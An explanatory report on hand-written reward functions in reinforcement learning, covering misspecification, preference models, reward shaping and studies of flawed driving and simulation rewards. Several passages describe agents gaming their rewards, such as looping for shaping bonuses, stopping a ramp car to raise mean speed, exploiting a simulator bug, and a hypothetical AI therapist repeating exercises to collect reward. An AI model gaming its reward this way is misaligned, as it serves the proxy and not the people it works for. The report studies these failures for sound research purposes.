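# Rule-based reward functions as proxies for human behaviour and preferences

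## What a rule-based reward function is and what it stands for

A rule-based reward function is a scoring formula that a person writes in advance. A computer uses its rules, the quantities they count and the weight given to each quantity to calculate how good an action, outcome or answer is. No part of the formula is fitted to data, unlike a learned reward model, which is a neural network that developers train on examples of human judgement. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Researchers now use hand-written scores for other purposes too, mostly where they would otherwise have to ask or observe a great many people.

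### A robot with two rules

A robot that carries parcels around a town is an example of an agent. At any moment it is in some state (where it stands, what it carries, who is walking nearby). It takes an action, such as rolling forward or waiting, and a new state follows. Its policy specifies which action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of these numbers over a shift. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that a parcel delivered now counts for slightly more than one delivered in an hour. Training is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

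Suppose the owner awards 10 points for a parcel and deducts 5 for a collision. Parcels and collisions are the features, 10 and −5 are the weights, and over a shift the return is

return = 10 × (parcels delivered) − 5 × (collisions).

A shift with twelve parcels and three collisions scores 105. More features only make the formula longer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, built a grid-world delivery task for an experiment. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for running into a sheep, −1 for each move on white road, −2 for each move on brick, +1 for a coin and −1 for a roadblock.

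The absolute size of these numbers carries no information, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For this reason, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation in which a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and the whole function expresses an ordering of policies from better to worse. Adding a constant, however, can change the ranking. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 points are added to every step, each step earns 1 point and the best policy is never to reach the goal.

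### Proxy reward, true reward and misspecification

The robot's owner chose the 5-point deduction without much thought. If pressed, she would say that a collision, which can dent cars and frighten pedestrians, is as bad as losing three deliveries, so the deduction should be 30 points. The formula she wrote, which the robot optimises, is the proxy reward, and the formula she would endorse on reflection is the true reward. Outside textbook examples, nobody can write down the true reward, which is why people use a proxy.

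Now compare two policies. The fast one delivers twelve parcels a shift and hits three things; the careful one delivers nine and hits nothing.

| Policy | Proxy return (collision −5) | True return (collision −30) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 120 − 15 = 105 | 120 − 90 = 30 |
| Careful | 90 | 90 |

If these are the only policies available, training on the proxy selects the fast one and the owner gets 30 where she could have had 90. That shortfall is what misspecification means. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define it formally. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward r, and π\*(r) for a policy that is optimal for r. A proxy r̂ is misspecified in a given environment if

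J_r(π\*(r̂)) < J_r(π\*(r)).

Whether a reward function is misspecified depends on the given environment. On streets so empty that no policy ever hits anything, the owner's careless formula is not misspecified, because the collision term never affects the reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering language models, uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it does not rank policies in the same order as the true objective. A proxy that ranks two bad policies in the wrong order but still ranks the right policy first is misspecified under this definition but not under the weaker one. This report uses the weaker definition because it concerns what training would produce. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. This is a case of Goodhart's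 law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it.

In many experiments, the "true reward" is also a formula, which the researchers write and hide from the agent. This makes the proxy's shortfall easy to measure, but comparing two formulas doesn't test whether the "true reward" matches any real person's preferences.

### What people prefer, what they do, and what somebody wrote down

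Preferences, behaviour and reward functions are easy to confuse. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, and behaviour is what the person does. A reward function is text someone wrote to represent one or the other.

Suppose a courier takes the long road past the school every morning. She may like that road, she may not know the short cut, or she may have known it once and kept to her habit. A log of her routes records her behaviour but is consistent with all three explanations. Economists have a tradition of inferring preferences directly from choices, called revealed preference, and machine learning adopted a softer version of it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, "Boltzmann rationality", in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). At β = 0 the person chooses at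 random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option. The paper objects that people's errors are not random. Framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and misjudged probabilities push choices in consistent directions, so a model that treats error as noise will mistake biases for preferences.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. They show that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. The courier may be maximising a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does. She may be minimising the negative of that reward, or her planner may ignore rewards altogether. Preferring simple explanations does not rule these out, because they are about as short as an explanation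 can be, and every sensible account has a similarly simple counterpart with the opposite reward. This argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. Even without it, observation alone cannot settle what someone wants, so an analyst has to add assumptions about how people go wrong.

A reward function written to predict the courier's routes will therefore probably differ from one written to describe what she would like. Evidence that one is right does not by itself support the other.

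### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry formula

One can also ask. Show a person two behaviours or two answers, A and B, and record which she prefers: that record is a preference label. To connect labels with rewards, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's reward rises above the other. Measured in tens of points, the proxy gives the fast shift above 10.5 and the careful shift 9. A judge who followed the proxy would therefore choose the fast shift with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Under the true reward, the scores are 3 and 9, and the judge would choose the fast shift about once in 400 comparisons.

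If the example had used single points, the first difference would have been 15 and the judge would have chosen the fast shift almost every time. The scale of the reward therefore determines how noisy the judge is here, although it does not affect which policy is best. This formula is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, and the scale has the same effect as β in that model.

A program can use the formula to draw labels from a given reward, or to search for the reward that makes a given set of labels most probable. Developers use the second method to train reward models from human feedback. Both uses assume that a single set of scores can represent people's preferences. If a majority prefers A to B, another majority prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, no set of scores can fit, because r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would all have to be positive, but they must add up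 to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives this as a limit on any single-number reward, however finely the model can tell answers apart.

When the items are short clips of behaviour, r is usually the sum of rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues doubted that people judge this way. They describe one car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher sum of rewards, because only the second has touched anything. They propose using regret instead, which measures how far the clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point, and so takes account of where the clip ends.

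The researchers tested both models on people recruited online, who first learned the delivery task with the rewards expressed in dollars and then compared pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. They measured each model by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the answers people gave. Coin-flipping scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. Regret described the preferences better, but neither model did much better than chance. The conditions were also favourable, since participants had been taught the reward function and those who failed to learn it had been removed.

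### Four jobs for a hand-written reward

Rule-based reward functions were originally used to train agents. The reward stands for what the designer wants, and the agent need not resemble a person. A delivery robot, for example, doesn't have to drive like a human courier. Language models are also trained this way when a program computes the reward by running unit tests on their code or checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. In this use, divergence from real people means that the policy earns less true reward than the best available policy or, when nobody can write the true reward, that the people it serves reject the behaviour they see.

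Developers also use rule-based reward functions to label answers. They write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a grader (a program or a language model) decides which criteria an answer meets. The scores then serve as training data or as a benchmark result. The relevant comparison is with the labels that informed people would give the same answers. The two can differ because the criteria leave out something people care about or because the grader misapplies good criteria.

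In research on learning from preferences, a hand-written reward function often imitates a human judge. A scripted teacher computes the rewards of two behaviours and uses them to issue a preference label, which saves the cost of recruiting people while a method is being developed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for instance, drew the labels in their experiments from a Bradley-Terry model. The standard for such a teacher is how closely it matches people's judgements, rather than whether its labels are correct. If people hesitate, contradict themselves or answer "can't tell", an option Knox and colleagues gave their participants, then a teacher that never does so differs from them even when its labels are correct.

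Lastly, a reward can determine how a simulated person behaves, such as a virtual partner for a robot or a simulated user who plays the human side of a conversation. The aim is then to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes and detours. A reward that ranks outcomes exactly as people do may still fail at this, because a program that maximises it thoroughly will do things that no tired or distracted person would. Conversely, a simulation that reproduces people's behaviour may use a reward that none of them would recognise as their aim.

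### Can a reward express every goal?

All four jobs depend on the assumption that a sum of numbers can represent what a person wants. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the strong form of this assumption as the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

The hypothesis has counterexamples if it is taken literally, with a reward that depends only on the current step (a "Markov" reward). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some pairs of task and environment, no Markov reward function can convey the task to an agent. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". For the parcel robot, the equivalent might be to keep to one side of the street all day, either left or right. Suppose there are two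 streets and some reward makes both left-left and right-right optimal. Then left and right must each be optimal in the first street, and likewise in the second, so left-right is also optimal, which the task forbids. Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and under nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of those sets. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Giving the robot a memory solves the street example, because once the state includes the side it chose first, a reward for staying there is easy to write.

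In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and find that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of utility theory: the person can compare any two prospects, has no cyclical preferences, keeps her ranking of two prospects when each is mixed with the same third one, and is indifferent between a middle-ranked prospect and some mixture of a better and a worse one. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same event in front of two histories only multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount.

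Ordinary goals can break these axioms. Suppose the owner wants as many parcels delivered as possible, with at most one expected collision a month. She must then reject a busy plan with two expected collisions in favour of a quieter plan with one. But if a coin toss decides between each plan and a day in the garage with no collisions, both options fall within the limit, and she prefers the one with the busy plan because it delivers more parcels. The coin toss has reversed her ranking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats biological drives as goals of this kind, with limits to stay within rather than amounts to maximise. The requirement that everything be comparable is also contentious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable values,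 and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of what people value is incomparable.

Human irrationality, however, is a weaker objection than it seems. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a courier who makes mistakes may still have a coherent aim. This supports using reward to describe what she wants, but gives no reason to expect that maximising the reward will reproduce what she does. Even for a coherent aim, the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, so the robot's owner still has to find out that the penalty for a collision should be 30 rather than 5.

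## How people write reward functions by hand

The owner of the parcel robot cannot look up the right penalty for a collision, so she guesses, trains the robot, watches what it does and changes the guess. Many reinforcement learning researchers never face this problem, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks that come with a reward function. In real applications, the choice of reward is a major factor in whether the project succeeds, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024). There is little guidance on how to choose it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the field's standard textbook has four paragraphs on designing a reward function when no measure of performance exists in advance.

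### Guess, train, watch, edit

The designer first chooses the features. She lists what she cares about and looks for a measurable quantity to stand for each item. This is hard even for a simple item like progress towards a destination. The obvious measure is the fraction of the route covered, but by that measure a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues prefer the cancellations, and most commuters probably would too. Anything the designer leaves off the list has no effect on the reward, so a car whose reward covers progress but not comfort gets no reward for braking gently.

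Next, the designer gives each feature a weight, usually adds up the weighted features, and trains an agent on the total. Suppose the parcel robot clips pedestrians, so she raises the collision penalty from 5 to 50. The retrained robot stays in the depot, where it cannot hit anyone. When she deducts a point for every minute it stands still, it drives round the yard. She then replaces that deduction with a small bonus for every metre it travels towards the customer, and stops adjusting the function when parcels start to arrive.

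Each time she goes through this loop, she has to work out why the robot behaves as it does. If it stays in the depot, the formula may favour staying, or the learning algorithm may have failed to discover that delivering brings a higher reward. Editing the formula makes sense in the first case. It may also correct the behaviour in the second, but then she has changed the statement of what she wants to help one particular algorithm.

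### Weights are exchange rates

Suppose a designer gives a car +1 for each metre driven and −100 for each crash. She may have chosen 100 because it seems large compared with 1, but it also means that 100 metres of driving make up for a crash. A car that crashes every 100 metres has a return of zero, the same as a parked car, so an agent trained on this reward is indifferent between the two. If the car can average 101 metres between crashes, driving gives a higher return than staying parked.

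With the same penalty of 100 points per crash, driving ten kilometres with 50 crashes earns 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 points, while driving four kilometres without crashing earns 4,000, so the agent scores higher on the drive with 50 crashes. If the designer wants a car to stay parked unless it can drive 100,000 kilometres per crash, the penalty has to be 100 million points, a number few people would reach by judging how bad a crash feels compared with a metre of driving.

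Some published reward functions contain strange trade-offs. In the reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator released in 2017, the agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for completely destroying the car, which it recovers by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The agent still has some reason to avoid crashing, because it loses 2 points for straying fully into the other lane and a collision ends the episode, along with any further reward. A 2019 paper on motorway driving deducts 10 points for a collision and awards 0.5 for overtaking a vehicle, so twenty overtakings offset one collision.

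Knox and colleagues suggest making the trade-offs between features explicit by expressing every feature in money. Some conversions already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure government agencies use to weigh small risks of death against costs. For other features, such as frightening a passenger by braking late, somebody would still need to find out what people are willing to pay.

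### What nineteen driving papers rewarded

In a paper first released in 2021, Knox, who also led the study of regret and preferences described earlier, and colleagues examined how good published reward functions are. They gathered all 13 papers they could find on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added six from respected venues on driving. They picked ten of the 19 arbitrarily for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. They then applied eight checks to each reward function, wherever they had enough information. Failing any of the first five checks in the table below means that the reward function has a fault, while the last three are warnings.

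| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than for an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | Outcomes ranked against human consensus | 7 of 9 put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Accepted crash rate compared with human drivers | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
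| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing features | Outcomes that earn or cost nothing | 10 of 10 lack at least one |
| Redundant features | Two features that count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the paper | 9 of 10 |

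Knox and colleagues got their results on crashes by comparing three imaginary drives. In the first the car reaches its destination, in the second it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. They assume that everyone would prefer a parked car to a certain crash. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Under CARLA's reward function, a car on a one-kilometre route earns 1,003 points if it arrives, 501 if it crashes halfway and 0 if it stays parked.

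The two rewards that ranked the drives correctly could still be reckless about risk. One comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. It gives +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and earns 0.8. A crash halfway earns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit runs out earns −1. To find the risk at which the agent no longer cares whether it goes or waits, let p be the chance of success and set the two options equal:

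−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83.

That is about five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is some 20 metres long, so driving that causes a crash roughly every 110 metres is acceptable under this reward. The strictest of the nine rewards, from a 2019 system for driving through crowds, requires about a kilometre per crash. Knox and colleagues found that even this strictest reward allows crashes 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine papers trained its agent on a racing game, so its reward should not be expected to reflect road safety.

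These figures are the crash rates that the rewards allow, and the trained cars may crash much less often. An agent that can drive safely still gets the most reward by arriving (1,003 points against 501 in CARLA). The allowed crash rate matters when safe driving isn't possible. For example, an agent trained on one of these rewards would set off in a blizzard, when a sensible person would leave the car at home.

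Designers keep the penalty for crashing low so that the agent can learn to drive. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is large, its best option is to stay parked, so it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They propose fixing the true weight at the start, training with a much smaller one, and raising it step by step as the agent improves. They did not test this, and left it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks.

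The last two rows of the table concern how researchers work. Eight of the ten papers explain how the reward was chosen, and in all eight the researchers wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand until the agent behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten states its full problem: the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. Without all of these, readers cannot work out the exchange rates between the terms of the reward. For example, if the reward deducts 0.1 per step, an idling car loses a full point per second when a step lasts a tenth of a second, but a twentieth of a point per second when a step lasts two seconds. Both step lengths occur among the ten papers.

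Knox and colleagues worried about people editing a reward function because the agent learned poorly from it, and they knew of no research on the consequences. They accept some edits. For example, if a robot's owner realises from watching it that she cares about pedestrians' lawns, she should add lawns to the reward function.

### Thirty experts and one small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) first asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92% reported using trial and error. Their experiments used a task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it must then go back to the water to drink. An episode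 lasts 200 steps, and the true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

The designer fills in four numbers, one for each state the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The true score is also a reward of this form, (0, 0, 1, 1), so the researchers could measure any other choice of numbers against it.

The researchers first ran an experiment without human designers. They generated 5,196 plausible sets of reward values, trained a simple learning algorithm on each, and ranked the sets by the true score the agent collected during training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the sets again. When they changed the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they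 changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, it was 0.07. The reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) kept the agent fed for 5,000 to 20,000 of its 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. The discount factor also affects which policy is best, so this comparison mixes two effects. The learning rate does not, so the low correlation in that case means a reward's success depended almost entirely on how well it suited the algorithm's settings.

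For the second experiment, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for those whose agents finished in the top ten. Participants tried about four rewards on average. The researchers then retrained agents on all these rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did far better than their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with a common algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical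 model that matches its sample closely but fails on new data.

An overfitted reward is fragile but may still describe the right task, so the researchers also computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it earned the full true score. When food and water lay in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they lay in opposite corners, 47% passed, so 53% of these experts had written a reward that failed to express a task with four states to score. This is misspecification in the weaker sense defined earlier, because the test covers only the best policy. How the rewards ranked pairs of inferior behaviours is unknown.

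The participants' remarks as they thought aloud suggest why some of their reward functions failed. Most participants (83%) asked themselves how good each state was and gave it a number to match, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. Because this participant thought thirst mattered more than hunger, being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. These numbers seem to rank the states reasonably, but they can lead to bad behaviour when the agent adds them up over time. On average, thirst returns after ten steps, so a visit to the food earns about 10 points. In the worst layout, the walk back to the water takes nine steps at −1 each, and the agent may well be thirsty again before it reaches the food a second time. If it stays beside the water, it collects 0.3 on most steps at no risk, so its best policy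 is to keep drinking and never eat.

An hour spent on one toy task by a sample of mostly students is not enough to show how well professionals do on a project lasting months. Professionals have more time, but they also have more features to weigh and no true score to check against. Since 2023 researchers have used language models to write and revise reward functions, and other methods to correct them from human judgements, but someone still has to decide whether the resulting behaviour is what was wanted.

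Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two separate reward functions, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. In their study, 97% of participants combined the two by adding hints to the reward, although every algorithm available to them could learn from the true score alone.

### Extra reward for progress

Reward shaping adds smaller rewards as hints on the way to a distant goal. Without them, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal may wander for a very long time before it earns anything, and until then it has nothing to learn from. In the driving papers, cars earned points for keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. These behaviours usually accompany good driving but can also interfere with it. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

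The parcel robot's bonus for every metre towards the customer is also shaping, and the robot can exploit it. If the robot gets a point for each metre closer and loses nothing for moving away, it can roll ten metres forwards and ten metres back repeatedly, gaining 10 points each lap. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment, where researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting nearer to its goal and it learned to ride in circles.

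Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to a common source and showed how to avoid them. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For the robot, minus the distance to the customer would do. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then the difference

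F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ close to 1, the robot gains about a point for each metre forwards and gives it back for each metre in reverse, so a lap earns practically nothing.

This leaves the best policy unchanged because the shaping rewards over a whole run add up to the same total for every policy. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second contributes γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting multiplies by γ to give γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the final state. That last term shrinks to zero in an endless run, and is zero in a finite one if every ending has potential zero. The robot cannot influence where it starts, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, and policies rank as they do under the true reward. Poorly chosen potentials may slow learning,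 but they cannot make a bad policy optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, that is safe in every environment. Any other bonus may make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee holds only if the designer keeps the true reward separate from the shaping hints. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed this guarantee or any other, although the proof was about twenty years old.

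### A small bonus that stops the agent for good

A careless hint in a reward function can do damage out of proportion to its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a slight error produces the worst possible outcome. The error is to reward a step towards the goal (a means) as if it were valuable in itself (an end).

The agent moves between three states. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or continue to the goal, which gives a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state. A policy's score is its average reward per step.

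With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points per 102-step round, or 0.97 per step, the most any policy can earn.

To encourage the agent, the designer might give it 5 points per step in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. A full round would then earn 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state would earn 5 per step. An agent trained on this proxy enters the intermediate state and never leaves, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can reach.

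| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | 5 | −1 |

The agent earns more by staying in the intermediate state once that state's reward exceeds about 0.99 points, less than a hundredth of the reward for the goal, so a bonus of 5 is more than enough to keep it there. The threshold is this low because the agent waits so long in the common state. If it left that state after 15 steps on average, a full round would earn 105 points in 17 steps, or 6.2 per step, and the bonus of 5 would do no harm. With a bonus of M/20, staying becomes more rewarding once the average wait exceeds 19 steps.

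Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as blending the true reward of each state with its value, meaning the reward a person expects to follow from being there. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. With the numbers above, a blend of 97% reward and 3% value gives it about 1.9 points relative to the common state, which is enough to keep the agent there. They prove that, however small the share of value, there are environments of this form, with a large enough M and a small enough ε, in which the agent stays for ever.

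Their theorem covers only the three-state environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit high-reward states and can easily stay in a low-reward state that leads to them. Their closest example to a real case comes from a 2018 study in which other researchers trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the therapist earns the most by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on to longer ones.

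An agent stuck on a ladder is easy to spot. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had already removed them. Designers are less likely to notice milder cases. In one of those papers, racing cars were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, so they never took the fastest line.

The potential-based form removes the trap in the three-state example. If the intermediate state has a potential of 5, the other two have a potential of 0, and rewards are undiscounted, the agent gains 5 points on arrival and loses 5 on departure. Staying adds nothing to the true −1 per step, so moving on is again the best policy at 0.97. To use this form, however, the designer has to know which of her numbers describe the goal and which describe her beliefs about how to reach it.

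## Why optimising a hand-written reward drives it away from its purpose

Designers seldom know which of the numbers in their reward functions are wrong, but researchers can introduce a wrong number on purpose to see its effect. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote a true reward for each of four simulated tasks. They then wrote nine proxies with known faults, trained agents on them, and recorded how much true reward the agents earned.

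### Nine rewards with known faults

In the traffic task, an algorithm controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID task, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules each day for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

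Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three kinds. A proxy has the wrong weights if it counts the right things in the wrong proportions, as when the parcel robot's reward deducts 5 points for a collision instead of 30. It has the wrong concept (the paper's term is "ontological") if it measures one quantity when the designer cares about another, such as the speed of cars instead of the length of journeys. It has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the area the designer cares about. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

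| Task | Wrong | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Concept | Speed instead of journey time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID | Weights | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
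| COVID | Concept | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Weights | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Glucose | Concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered it, compared with three of the four with the wrong concept. These are too few cases to show that wrong weights are the safer mistake, and the robot's owner lost two-thirds of her return because of one such mistake.

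### Faster traffic, longer journeys

In one version of the traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaces journey time with average speed. Small neural networks trained on this proxy let the ramp car merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so nobody on the motorway had to brake.

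In an invented example with 21 cars, stopping the ramp car earns more proxy reward than letting it merge. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second, but the ramp car waits so long that it takes 600 seconds to cover 3 kilometres.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 27 m/s | (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 = 28.6 m/s |
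| Mean time over 3 km | 111 s | (20 × 100 + 600) / 21 = 124 s |

Twenty drivers save about 11 seconds each, or 222 seconds in all, but the driver on the ramp loses 489. Mean speed barely reflects this loss, because a stationary car counts as one zero among 21 speeds however long it waits, while its journey time keeps growing. If the ramp car got through in less than 333 seconds, the mean journey would also be shorter, and choosing by mean speed would have given the better policy.

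### What happened as the agents improved

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In the harmful cases, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these cases, the change came at a particular size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, such as stopping the ramp car. They call this a phase transition, and testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

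Size is only one form of capability. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration kept the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly.

Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even in fully trained agents. Of those tested, only the proxy that replaced journey time with speed in the merging task was negatively correlated. These results are compatible with the harm because Pan and colleagues calculated each correlation over 30 runs of one policy, which does not show what happens when training changes the policy. The parcel robot's fast policy, for example, might deliver a lot and hit nothing on a quiet day, but deliver little and hit five people on a crowded one. Its proxy and true returns would then rise and fall together, even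 though the careful policy would be better on average.

In the four harmless cases, the true reward did not fall as networks grew. The Riverraid proxy with a shooting penalty rewarded the plane for surviving with as few shots as possible, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better and collected points for passing checkpoints. A few agents instead exploited a bug in the simulator. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement also caused no drop as networks grew, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the agent's true reward rose and then fell. So a proxy that is harmless as networks grow may still do damage under another kind of optimisation, such as longer training.

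Some of the harm is open to dispute, because the researchers also wrote the true rewards. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political damage from strict rules when few people are visibly ill. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward there is based on the financial cost to a patient with little money. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin still cost more than it saved. A health ministry might prefer the proxy's policy in the COVID task, as might a well-insured patient in the glucose task.

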